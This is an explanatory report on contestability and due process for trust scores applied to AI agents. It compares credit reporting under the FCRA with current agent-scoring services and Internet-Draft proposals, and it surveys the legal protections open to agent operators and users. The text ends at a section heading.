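# Contestability and due process for trust scores applied to AI agents

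## What is a trust score for an AI agent, and why compare it with a credit score?

A trust score for an AI agent is an automatically computed number or grade that expresses how far others can rely on the agent or on whoever runs it. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone, such as browsing, booking or buying. Companies and protocol designers have begun to build these scores so that shops, banks and websites can decide which agents to let in, and some have modeled them on credit scores. Since 1970, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has given people ways to see and correct the files that lenders use to judge them, but nothing comparable exists yet for agents.

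Suppose a traveller asks a shopping agent to buy headphones. When the agent tries to pay, the shop's server requests the agent's score from an outside company. The score is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shop refuses the order because its minimum is 0.5. The traveller sees only a message that the transaction failed, and the company that runs the agent sees one lost order among thousands. Neither learns that the agent has a score, or that the score is low, perhaps because another website mistook a stranger's scraper for this agent. The shop couldn't tell them why the score was low, because it received only the number.

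The refusals that reached the press in autumn 2026 had simpler causes. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), quoting The Verge, describes large sites blocking Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and other agents. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they keep agents out of customer accounts for security reasons, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. These are policies that anyone can find out about. Walmart's case is closer to the headphones example, because an automatic system obstructed an agent that the shop had agreed to serve. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists being mistaken for a scraper among the reasons agents fail. A Ukrainian summary of that article, InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), reports that Walmart's ordinary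 bot checks got in Muse's way even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners.

A website that bans all agents loses more sales as agents bring more customers. Meta reported 10 million US downloads of Muse in 40 days and an average purchase above $200 (Birch, 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days, though it sells verification of shopping agents and so has an interest in the figure (Angelo, 2026, *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*). But a site that admits every agent also admits scrapers and thieves. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that websites publish their rules in a form agents can read, welcome the agents that comply, and block only those that don't. A trust score also sorts agents, but a third party makes the judgment.

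### The parties

Every trust score involves more people than the shop and the shopper. The table sets them beside their counterparts in credit reporting.

| Role | Credit reporting | Agent scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct goes on record | Borrower | Agent |
| Who answers for that conduct | Borrower | Operator: the person or company that runs the agent |
| Who wanted the loan or the goods | Borrower | User: the person or business for whom the agent acts |
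| Furnisher, who supplies the data | Lender or debt collector | Website, payment company or other agent that reports on an agent's conduct |
| Scorer, who computes the score | Credit bureau or scoring company | Credit bureau, security company or other issuer |
| Relying party, who decides with the score's help | Lender, landlord, insurer or employer | Shop, website, bank or another agent |

(The FCRA calls the relying party a "user" of the report. Here "user" always means the agent's customer.)

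The borrower appears in three rows of the middle column. A person who applies for a loan knows roughly what they have borrowed and repaid, is held responsible for it, and is affected by a refusal. Knowledge of an agent's record is split among several parties. The traveller knows what they asked for but not what the same agent did for other customers. The operator may have logs of what the agent did, but not the reports that websites filed about it.

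### How a credit file becomes a score

A bank that issues a credit card reports the account to a bureau as a "tradeline", a running record of the debt and whether payments arrive on time. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, stresses that this reporting is voluntary and inconsistent. Some furnishers, the companies that supply the data, report every payment, others report only late ones, and a few report nothing until they have written off a debt. The bureau must then match each tradeline to the right person by name, birth date and Social Security number, which is hard when two customers share a name and the furnisher has left out the other details.

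The attached tradelines and public records, such as bankruptcies, make up the file. A scoring company, sometimes the bureau itself, runs the file through a statistical model that estimates the chance of a particular event, such as default on a car loan. The usual inputs are payment history, the share of available credit in use (a $3,000 balance on a $5,000 limit counts as 60%), the length of the record, recent applications and the mix of loan types. Each company chooses its own weights and keeps them secret. Because files differ between bureaus and models differ between companies, one person has many scores at once.

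Agent scoring would follow the same steps. Websites and other agents record what an agent does, a scorer matches those records to an identifier and computes a number, and the relying party applies its own threshold. A mistake can enter at any of these stages. A furnisher can report something false, a scorer can attach a true report to the wrong party, or the model can make a bad inference from an error-free file. Reading the file will expose the first two kinds of mistake but not the third.

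### Why Congress passed the FCRA

Credit bureaus existed before credit scores, and the early ones relied largely on gossip. *Case Study*, a set of teaching slides on the Fair Credit Reporting Act by the computer scientist Bellovin, traces them to the mid-nineteenth century, when they collected talk about wealthy people, often from servants, such as who gambled or had cut back on dinners. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes investigators in the 1960s who questioned neighbours about a person's drinking, sexual orientation and unmarried partners, and who sometimes invented damaging details. Bureaus also confused one person with another and recorded debt lawsuits without their outcomes. People had no right to see their own files, so they could not correct them. Computers were also making it practical to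 keep such records on almost everyone.

Representative Leonor Sullivan and Senator William Proxmire spent years on the bill that became the FCRA in 1970. As it stands after several rounds of amendment, the Act gives people four main protections:

- Access: people may see their own files, free of charge once a year from each of the three national bureaus.
- Accuracy: bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to keep the files correct.
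- Dispute: when someone challenges an entry, the bureau must investigate and correct any error, normally within 30 days.
- Notice of adverse action: a lender or other relying party that refuses someone, or offers worse terms, because of a bureau's report must tell them so.

The traveller with the headphones has none of these. The missing notice does the most damage, because without it nobody knows there is a file to ask for. Even for credit reports, Congress did not impose a duty of accuracy on furnishers, which supply the data, until 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service.

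Contestability is the scored party's practical ability to learn of a score, challenge it and have it changed. Due process, an older and more demanding idea, is fair procedure before or after a harmful decision: notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decider. In American constitutional law, due process binds governments, so a private scorer owes only the procedures that a statute or contract requires. The FCRA requires notice, but its dispute procedure is far from a hearing before an impartial decider, because the bureau that sold the report also investigates the complaint.

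### The industry's own comparison

The comparison with credit scores comes from the people who build agent scores. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, includes a table that matches the parts of the two systems. The Social Security number corresponds to an identifier for the agent and another for its owner, payment history to records of the agent's actions, and the secret formula of a company like FICO to the secret formula of whoever scores the agent. The document, known as AGTP-TRUST, is an Internet-Draft from June 2026, a working paper of the kind that individuals submit to the body that develops the internet's technical standards. It is one company's early proposal and has no official standing. Hood invites the credit bureaus by name to become scorers and argues that what they have built, including their dispute handling, "transfers naturally to agent trust scoring".

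In April 2026 the credit bureau Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust, a service that ties an agent to a verified consumer and includes "dynamic trust scoring for AI agents". The announcement's example is also a purchase of noise-cancelling headphones, which goes well.

Hood's claim is plausible for the systems that collect data and sell scores. It is much less obvious for dispute handling, which the bureaus developed for people, who differ from software in ways that matter to a scorer.

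### Where agents differ from borrowers

A borrower is one person with a fixed date of birth, but an operator can run thousands of copies of an AI agent at once, register it under a new name, or replace the model inside it overnight. After a replacement, the agent's old record may be of little use in predicting its new behaviour. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports tests that the web consultancy Merj began in November 2025. In those tests, agents changed so much as their models evolved that a task that failed in December might succeed months later, while a new model could fail in a new way. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service says that a consumer's credit score keeps its predictive power for roughly one to two years if repayment habits hold steady.

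Renaming an agent causes the opposite problem, because a new name has no history and lets an operator escape a bad record. Hood suggests a middling score of 0.40 to 0.60 for new agents, so an operator whose agent deserved its score of 0.10 would gain by registering it again. Tying the score to the owner prevents this, but then one bad agent could lower the scores of all the owner's other agents.

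Customers of a popular agent may also have to share one trust score, whereas borrowers share a credit file with strangers only by mistake. If the score attaches to the agent as a whole, one customer's fraud can count against all the others. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a position paper from Cloudflare, which handles traffic and security for many websites. Cloudflare's central complaint is that a website can often identify only the agent, not the person behind it. The company now offers its client websites a way to act against one abusive account without shutting out everyone else on the same agent.

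Speed also complicates disputes. A checkout decision takes milliseconds, and for a purchase Hood recommends that the relying party accept only a score computed within the past 30 seconds. The FCRA, by contrast, allows 30 days for a dispute. By the time anyone investigates the refused headphone purchase, the score of 0.31 will be long out of date, and the scorer may have changed its model. Bellovin asks whether anyone could rerun a credit application with data from an earlier date if the AI system deciding it retrains continuously. For agents, that depends on whether somebody kept the score, its inputs and the model version from the moment of refusal.

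Finally, an agent has no legal personality. It owns nothing, cannot sue, and loses nothing when a shop turns it away. The interests at stake belong to the operator, who loses business, and to the user, who goes without the headphones or pays more for them elsewhere. The two may want different things, because a user can switch to another agent, while an operator with a wrong score still has it at the next shop. The FCRA protects "consumers", meaning individuals, but many operators are companies.

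### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A score can err in the agent's favour or against it.

| | The agent is trustworthy | The agent is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as trustworthy | Correct: the order goes through | False positive: the shop serves a fraudster's agent |
| Scored as untrustworthy | False negative: the shop turns away an honest customer's agent | Correct: the shop refuses |

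"Positive" here means that the score rates the agent as trustworthy. Fraud teams often reverse the terms. They call an alarm a positive, so to them the refused headphones would be a false positive. The Congressional Research Service calls the same two errors in lending type 1 (a loan to someone unusually likely to default) and type 2 (a refusal to someone who would probably have repaid).

Better data can reduce both errors. Moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other. If the shop lowered its bar from 0.5 to 0.3, the headphones order would go through, but so would some orders whose payments later fail. The shop learns of those errors when the payments fail, but it doesn't learn of false negatives because it never sees how a refused order would have turned out. The operator or the user therefore has to seek the correction, and in the headphones case neither knows that the score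 exists.

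## How are agents scored today, and what can an operator do about a bad score?

An operator's options depend on who issued the score. Five scoring designs have enough public documentation to check. Experian and Cloudflare run theirs as commercial services. ERC-8004 is a set of registries on public blockchains, where an agent's clients leave reviews that anyone can read. The other two are Internet-Drafts: Hood's AGTP-TRUST and Sharif's *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (2026).

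Both drafts are individual proposals, not adopted standards. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Sharif's draft is labelled "Standards Track", but this only indicates the status its author hopes it will reach. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body concerned, is still working on the more basic problem of how to identify an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at the IETF's recent San Francisco meeting kept returning to this question.

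### Services already in use

At checkout, Experian's Agent Trust issues a token as evidence of the link between an agent, a verified consumer and the consumer's device. A separate registry holds a score for each agent. Experian says it bases the score on the agent's behaviour and "other risk signals", but it doesn't name those signals or give the score's scale. *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, Experian's product page, tells businesses that they can use the scores to approve "known-good agents" and to challenge or block agents they can't verify. A new agent with no record would seem to fall into the second group, even if it has done nothing wrong.

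An agent's standing may also change in the middle of a purchase. *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the bot-detection company DataDome joined Agent Trust on October 1. DataDome monitors an agent's behavior and updates its trust signals throughout a visit, and says it needs under 2 milliseconds to assess a session. This could catch an agent hijacked after it has shown valid credentials, but it could also stop an honest agent halfway through an order because it browsed in an unusual way. The announcement included no technical specification, so it is unclear whether a bad session also lowers the agent's lasting score in Experian's registry.

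Experian promises businesses an auditable record for "disputes, chargebacks and compliance review", which helps a shop when a customer contests a payment. Neither the launch announcement nor the product page describes a way for an operator to look up its agent's score, find out why it is low or ask for a correction. Experian does run a dispute process for credit files, because the FCRA requires one.

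Cloudflare classifies each bot or agent as Verified or not, rather than giving it a numeric score. This classification matters because roughly a fifth of all websites sit behind Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself honestly, for example with a cryptographic signature or a published list of network addresses. The agent must also obey each site's published crawling rules, keep its request rate reasonable, and neither attack sites nor evade their owners' preferences. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of such evasion in August 2025.

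Verified status alone used to be enough for a bot to get access. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that access now depends on the bot's category, such as search, training or agents that act for a person. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training and agent traffic on pages that carry ads, for websites that newly join its network, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026). An operator can therefore lose access because its bot is in the wrong category, as well as because the bot has lost verified status. Cloudflare reserves the right to reassign a bot's category when its documentation or behaviour doesn't match its application.

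If a service breaches any of the requirements, Cloudflare removes it from the global allowlist. The company's examples of a breach include traffic that doesn't fit the stated purpose, unpatched vulnerabilities, and an attacker breaking into the service's network addresses. In the last case the operator is the victim, but removal still makes sense while the attacker has control, because websites would otherwise let the attacker's traffic in. The page doesn't describe any warning before removal, any way to contest the finding, or any way to be reinstated after fixing the breach. Presumably the operator fills in the application form again.

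Since August 28, 2026, applicants have been able to track, edit and resubmit applications in their Cloudflare dashboard. In *BotBase for Operators*, Cloudflare's announcement of the change, Laxman concedes that operators used to have no easy way to check on an application or learn why it had failed. Software now checks each application for duplicates and tests whether the claimed proof of identity works, and staff review the ones it flags. Laxman also promises rejected applicants a reason and steps they can act on. But the updated version of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that the dashboard does not show the reason for a rejection and that applicants should contact Support. Cloudflare also plans tools for managing a live listing but has given no date. So even on Laxman's account, the improvements help operators who are trying to get onto the list more than those Cloudflare has removed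 from it.

### Hood's proposal and the dispute process it borrows

In a newer version of AGTP-TRUST, which Hood published on October 30, 2026, a scorer called the issuer gives each agent a score from 0 to 1. New agents start near the middle. The issuer may be a credit bureau, a new company or whoever governs the platform where the agent is registered, and it signs the score to prevent tampering. Relying parties may refuse an agent with a low score, send its request to a person for review or let it do less than usual.

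Hood names five dimensions that can go into the score:

- provenance: how firmly the issuer has established the agent's identity
- attestation: technical evidence of what software the agent is running
- behavioural history: violations of its permissions or budget, rejected work and time in service
- peer reputation: reports from other agents and authorities, for which the draft so far defines no method
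- compliance: recent cooperation with audits and other governance rules

The formula that combines the dimension values is the issuer's commercial secret. Hood recommends that issuers publish a general description of their method and show the separate values, but requires neither. Even an operator who gets the values can't reproduce the score. In the draft's example, an agent has 0.95 for provenance, 0.80 for attestation, 0.70 for behavioural history and 0.85 for compliance, with no value for peer reputation. Those four average 0.825, yet the overall score is 0.78. The operator can guess that behavioural history lowered the score, but can't tell from the number which incident was responsible or whether it happened.

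Hood is stricter about a score's age than about its accuracy. Its recommended maximum age ranges from 24 hours for simple queries to 30 seconds for purchases. These limits stop an agent from presenting an old, high score after its conduct has worsened. They don't correct a false report, because an issuer that recalculates from the same faulty record gets the same faulty score. They can also make an agent's good score too old to use. Hood advises issuers to refresh scores at least every five minutes for agents that make purchases, but a score refreshed every five minutes would meet the 30-second limit only a tenth of the time.

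One change in the October version does protect agents from a scorer's mistake. If the issuer leaves out when it computed the score, the relying party must treat the agent as having no score and may not reject its identity document for that reason alone.

Hood still expects the bureaus' dispute procedures to carry over. The draft has sections on registration, freshness, signatures, security and the conduct of relying parties, but none on disputes. A bureau that joined the scheme might bring its own procedure, but a start-up without one could issue scores in the same format, and the shop's software could not detect whether anyone had ever had the chance to challenge them.

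### One failed identity check

Sharif's draft is the most specific of the five, so a reader can follow a single mistake through it. The current version, dated August 26, 2026, keeps the scoring rules of the first version from March. A "Trust Authority" scores each agent from 0 to 100 on five dimensions, each worth 20%: whether its code matches its declared specification, how many of its past transactions succeeded, how consistently it behaves, how long it has been active, and how few anomalies it has on record. The Authority then adds or subtracts up to 30 points for recent conduct and deducts points for long inactivity. The total puts the agent in a band that limits its spending.

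| Score | Limit per transaction | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Suppose a small business's purchasing agent has values of 100, 80, 60, 25 and 60 on the five dimensions. They add up to 325, and 20% of that is 65. With no other adjustments, the agent may spend $1,000 at a time.

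Before a sale, a shop can test whether an agent is the one it claims to be. The shop or the Authority sends the agent a random string, called a challenge, and the agent has up to 60 seconds to sign it with a private key that only the real agent should hold. If an impostor gives the real agent's name and signs with the wrong key, the check fails. The Authority must then log a potential impersonation attempt and lower the real agent's score, by a recommended 10 points.

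The business's agent now has a score of 55, down 15%, and can spend $100 at a time, down 90%. Each successful purchase restores half a point, so ten purchases would return it to 60, perhaps within a day. But an agent must stay in the $100 band for at least 14 days before it can move up. Sharif added the waiting period to stop fraudsters from building a record with small purchases before one large theft. He made no exception for an agent that is regaining a level it already held.

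A score of 55 is the best case, because the failed check also adds to the agent's count of anomalies, which affects the fifth dimension. If the operator hasn't noticed the new limit, the agent might try to place a $400 order, which would be blocked, and it loses 2 points for every blocked order. Three orders within an hour for more than 85% of the limit count as "probing", which deducts another 15 points. The draft doesn't say whether blocked orders count towards those three. If they do, three attempts at the $400 order within an hour would bring the deductions to the 30-point cap, leaving the agent with a score of 35 and a limit of $10. It would then need at least 21 days and 50 successful purchases to regain its $1,000 limit, and ten more purchases to return to 65.

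The penalty is an example of misattribution, the recording of one party's conduct under another party's name. Misattribution in credit files is accidental, but here the rule itself causes it, as if a bank lowered a cardholder's credit score because a thief had typed the wrong PIN. Failed checks may mean that someone is targeting the agent, which is a reason to lower its limit and cap the loss if the attack later succeeds. A temporary limit would do this without marking the agent as less trustworthy, and the draft already gives the Authority an emergency freeze for serious cases. A bad signature is also evidence that the impostor does not have the key.

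Competitors could also use the rule on failed checks to damage an agent's record. Sharif claims that "external attackers cannot trigger anomalies without the agent's credentials", but the rule adds an anomaly precisely when someone lacks those credentials. Three deliberate failures would reach the 30-point cap. Sharif limits how fast anyone can request challenges, which defends against thousands of requests but not against the three needed here. An agent can also fail the check without an attacker by answering after the 60 seconds have run out, which produces a different error code but carries the same recommended penalty.

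Anyone can look up an agent's score, and the owner can log in to see the five dimension values, which the Authority withholds from the public to make gaming harder. Sharif also recommends that operators set up alerts for unusual activity. However, the draft sets out no dispute procedure, so an operator who could prove that the bad signature came from a stranger would have no way to submit the proof. Replacing the key doesn't help, because the score carries over to the new one. The draft's signed receipts, which record an agent's trust level at the time of a purchase, cover only authorised transactions, so an operator can't use one as evidence when disputing a refused order.

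Some scoring errors would need an appeal even if every record were true. An agent with a score of 45 that sits unused for 90 days loses 30 points, which leaves it at 15 with a spending limit of $0. The Authority lifts the penalty once the agent "resumes activity", but an agent that can't spend anything may have no way to resume.

### Reviews that nobody can delete

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains: one for identities, one for reviews, called feedback, and one for independent checks of an agent's work. It has no central scorer. The contracts have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents. *AgentValve* also cites measurements showing that over 98% of the feedback carries neither proof of payment nor a link to a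 task.

A client, human or software, posts a rating for an agent and may attach tags and a link to further details. Explorers, marketplaces and other services, not the registry, compute their own scores from these ratings, and relying parties choose which service to believe. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each identity is a token its owner can sell, so a buyer takes over the reviews along with the agent.

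In a later version of the proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a reviewer can revoke a bad review, and anyone can append a reply to it. docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library that works with the registry, includes both functions and gives the example of an agent that replies with proof of a refund. Neither remedy erases the review, which stays on the blockchain even after it is marked as revoked.

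Suppose an agent has ratings of 90, 90, 90 and a mistaken 10, which average 70. If the reviewer who gave the 10 revokes it, a scorer that ignores revoked reviews will compute 90. If the reviewer refuses, or has lost the key to the account that posted it, the operator can only reply. Quicknode, which runs one of the explorers, computes its score from unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 that have a suitable tag. Replies don't affect which ratings count, so the average there would stay at 70 however good the evidence in the reply. Other services might weigh replies, but the operator would have to check each one.

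There isn't an official score to appeal, either. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)*, a proposal to add privacy to the system, points out that anyone who asks the registry for a summary has to specify which reviewers to count, so two shops can legitimately get different averages for the same agent. As a result, the operator doesn't depend on a single scorer's goodwill, but no one has the authority to declare a review false.

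The registry for independent checks could one day offer something like a second opinion. An agent's owner can ask a validator to examine a piece of work and publish a result from 0 to 100. As of April 2026, the registry held too little for *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) to cover it. One outside project describes an add-on in the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*. The add-on runs on a test network and allows 24 hours for a challenge before a result becomes final. A challenge before the entry goes on record is better protection than a reply afterwards, but a day is too long to wait for a purchase at a checkout.

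### Scorers that take complaints

A few smaller or more specialised scorers go further. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, rates agents High, Medium or Low and publishes its criteria. Its *About Agent Trust Levels* explains that every agent starts at Medium and lists what an operator can do to move up, such as adopting cryptographic signatures and then contacting HUMAN. This is useful if the rating is correct, but for an operator who wants to dispute a wrong rating, the page provides a contact and no appeal process or deadline. An agent can also be rated Low for "lack of market adoption", which doesn't measure its behaviour and which its operator can't disprove.

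Agoragentic, a marketplace for agent services, is unusually frank about its scoring and appeals. It publishes the base weights of its ranking (30% each for reputation and success, 20% for cost, 10% each for speed and freshness) and discloses that its software can automatically suspend a listing after enough users flag it. Operators can email to ask for a review, but the company warns that a formal human appeal and a response deadline "are not presently guaranteed" unless a contract requires them.

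Abba Baba, another marketplace, has the nearest thing to a hearing. A buyer has 24 hours after delivery to dispute an agent's work. The platform freezes the payment while an administrator compares the request with the result and decides who gets the money. If the administrator finds the agent at fault, the platform cuts its trust score heavily. A person therefore looks at the evidence before this penalty is applied, which is the reverse of Sharif's sequence. However, the operator can't use the procedure to contest a score that is wrong for some other reason.

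A relying party could also supply part of what the scorers leave out. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of businesses and public services, Loosemore (2026) advises turning an agent away "politely, with a reason" when it fails a check. When an agent succeeds, he advises sending the person behind it a receipt, so that the person can challenge what the agent did. But a shop can explain a low score only if the scorer supplies reasons, and the shop that refused the headphones order had only a number to pass on.

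### The five designs compared

The table covers only what each company or author has documented, and a company may do more for an operator who writes in. "Notice" means the operator can learn of the score or decision, and "appeal" means someone must reconsider it. "Deadline" is the time limit for answering a complaint.

| Design | Notice | Reasons | Correction | Appeal | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
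| Experian Agent Trust | None documented | None documented | None documented | None documented | None |
| Hood's AGTP-TRUST | Score appears in the agent's identity document; no notice of refusals | Dimension values recommended, not required | No procedure defined | No procedure defined | None |
| Sharif's payment draft | Anyone can look up the score; alerts recommended | Dimension values for the owner; error code when an identity check fails | None; the agent has to earn the points back | None | None |
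| ERC-8004 | Reviews are public | Optional tags and link | Reviewer can revoke; anyone can reply | None | None |
| Cloudflare Verified | Public directory and application status; none documented for removal | For rejected applications, though Cloudflare's pages disagree on how; none documented for removal | Operator can edit an application and resubmit | None documented | None |

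## Which existing laws protect a scored agent's operator or user?

Legal protection depends mainly on whether the score describes a company or a human being, and on what the relying party uses it for. In *Consumer Protection* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed 49 scores with uses from marketing to fraud prevention. It found that no US federal law expressly governs all the scores that businesses assign to people, and recommended that Congress consider giving people the right to see and correct the data behind them. Existing laws cover some scores, but they leave out many of the situations in which a shop or website would turn an agent away.

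### A company that runs agents

The FCRA leaves companies out because it defines a "consumer" as an individual (GovInfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1681a*). The same section defines "person" to include corporations and partnerships, but Congress used that word for the bureaus that make reports, not for those they report on. The company that runs the headphones agent therefore can't use the FCRA to get its file or dispute an entry.

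The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects companies, but only when they deal with a creditor. If an operator's purchasing agent asks a parts supplier for 60 days to pay, and the supplier refuses because of the agent's score, the operator can demand the supplier's reasons. The operator has no such right under ECOA if the agent offers to pay immediately, because nobody has applied for credit. Paying by credit card seldom helps, because the regulation that implements ECOA generally doesn't treat a card issuer's refusal to authorise a purchase as an adverse action. Even when ECOA entitles the operator to reasons, it doesn't require the scorer to correct its records.

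A company can also sue for defamation over a false report. In 1976 Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses, told five subscribers that the Vermont contractor Greenmoss Builders had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old whom Dun & Bradstreet paid to read court papers had mistakenly attributed a former employee's bankruptcy filing to the company. Greenmoss found out only because its bank mentioned the report. Dun & Bradstreet sent the subscribers a correction but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were. A jury awarded Greenmoss $350,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985.

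An operator might bring a similar claim against a website that falsely reported its agent for scraping. A claim against the scorer would be harder, since the scorer could argue that a score of 0.31 is an opinion, not a statement of fact. Either way, the operator would first have to find out about the report, and suing over a few lost orders makes little sense.

The remaining federal option is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought a case against Dun & Bradstreet over its business credit reports, so companies have some regulatory protection. But operators can't sue under Section 5, and GAO notes that it gives nobody a specific right to view or correct the data behind a score. To challenge a score as unfair, the FTC must show that the score's harm outweighs its benefits. FTC staff told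 GAO that scores designed to protect people from fraud may not make good cases.

Deception can be easier to establish. The FTC accused the credit card company CompuCredit of hiding a scoring model that cut customers' credit limits when they used their cards for things like marriage counselling or tire repairs. CompuCredit settled, but the alleged deception was concealing the model, so a scorer that disclosed an equally crude model would be less vulnerable to this kind of claim.

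In the European Union, a company can get reasons and a complaint procedure from some platforms, but not from scorers as such. Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces, app stores and similar services. A platform that suspends a seller must state its reasons, including the facts it relied on, by the time the suspension takes effect. It must normally give 30 days' notice before closing the account. All but small platforms must offer a free internal complaint procedure, and a platform that reverses its decision must reinstate the seller promptly.

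An operator that sells its agent to consumers through an app store could use these rights if the store suspended the agent over a poor trust score. It couldn't use them against the headphones shop, because the agent is a customer there, not a seller. A company that only computes scores has no duties to the operator under the regulation, since it doesn't bring sellers and consumers together.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, with a transition period for some provisions, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It considered much of the regulation redundant given newer platform laws. One of these, the Digital Services Act, also requires an online platform to give reasons and offer a complaint procedure when it suspends an account for breaking its terms. A suspended seller would therefore keep some protection after repeal. Repeal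 would not affect an operator whose agent a shop has refused.

### A consumer whose agent has a score

A consumer has a better claim to the FCRA's protection, especially if the score is tied to them by name. Experian's Agent Trust is a good test case because it persistently links the agent to the customer, which allows for a "continuous, auditable history" of the person's identity and the agent's behaviour.

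For the Act to apply, the score must be a "consumer report". The definition has four elements, and the score must meet all of them:

- It is a communication of information, in any form.
- It comes from a consumer reporting agency, the Act's term for a credit bureau or similar business.
- It bears on a consumer's credit standing, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living".
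- Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected it, at least in part, to help establish the consumer's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or another purpose that the Act permits.

A score sent to a shop's server is plainly a communication. The other three elements are open to argument.

A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to supply consumer reports to others. Experian is one when it sells credit files, and a consumer's lawyer would argue that it does the same work for AI agents, because it gathers data, evaluates it and sells the result. But the definition is partly circular, because a consumer report must itself come from a consumer reporting agency. The seller's intentions therefore matter. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, a 2019 appeal that GAO summarises, the court held that Thomson Reuters's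 online research platform was outside the Act. The company had marketed the platform only for law enforcement, fraud prevention and identity verification, and had taken steps to hold customers to those uses. Experian also presents Agent Trust as a service for verifying identity and preventing fraud.

*Bearing on a consumer.* If the agent buys what its user tells it to buy, a record of unpaid or disputed orders reflects on the user. The persistent link strengthens this argument because it is meant to connect the agent's conduct to a known person. Experian could reply that the score describes software. Sending too many requests per second is strong evidence of how an agent was programmed, but almost no evidence of the traveller's character. Two makers of widely used fraud scores similarly told GAO that their products rate transactions, not people. The reply is convincing when thousands of customers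 share one score, but much weaker when each customer's copy of the agent has its own.

*Eligibility.* Buying headphones isn't credit, insurance or employment, so the traveller would have to rely on "another purpose" in the definition. According to EPIC's guide, one such purpose is a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer starts for personal, family or household reasons, which fits the headphones order. The Act's definition of an adverse action also includes decisions against a consumer's interests in a transaction the consumer initiated. But a shop that screens for fraud is checking whether an order is genuine, which isn't obviously the same as deciding whether the traveller is eligible to buy. GAO warns that scores designed solely for fraud prevention or identity verification may fail the test for this reason.

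The history of the Act supports arguments on both sides. A passage from the 1970 congressional debate gives low priority to the "possible mistaken turndown of a consumer for a luxury item". The greater worry was that computerised files could destroy a person's good name without their knowledge. One refused headphones order belongs in the first category, but a low score that follows a person from shop to shop is closer to the second.

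The eligibility element is probably the hardest for a consumer to prove when a shop uses the score at checkout, and the easiest when a lender or landlord relies on the same score. A scorer that wants to avoid the FCRA could therefore forbid its customers to use the score for loans, leases or jobs, and enforce the ban. Shops would still refuse agents at checkout, and the people behind those agents would have no federal right to dispute the score.

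Even if the consumer won the argument, the right to see their file would not cover risk scores, apart from certain credit scores. The traveller could find the false report of scraping and dispute it without learning that the score was 0.31. The website that filed the report also would not become a consumer reporting agency by describing its own dealings with the traveller, because the Act excludes reports that contain only the reporter's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer.

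Some state laws also offer protection. Californians can ask many businesses for the personal information held about them and have it deleted, and two companies that make marketing scores told GAO that they extend these rights to all US residents. But deletion is a poor remedy for someone with little recorded history, because an honest agent that loses its whole history along with one false entry becomes unknown again.

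Shoppers have also gone to court over The Retail Equation's customer scores, which help shops decide whether to accept returns. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims Including CCPA Claim* (2022) reports that the court dismissed a claim under California's consumer privacy law but allowed one for invasion of privacy to continue. The court was troubled by the company's alleged use of social media data, combined with purchase records, to build individual profiles. According to the shoppers, the score could penalise them for the people they knew. An agent score computed only from page requests and payments would look more like ordinary business record-keeping, which the court distinguished from this conduct. A privacy claim also challenges the collection of data, so it is poorly suited to correcting a score based on data that the scorer was entitled to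 collect.

New rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains that Colorado's law requires notice and disclosure when a business uses automated decision technology in "consequential decisions", while California's regulations cover "significant decisions". Both cover decisions such as hiring, but a refused order for headphones would probably not qualify under either.

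### The Eightfold suit

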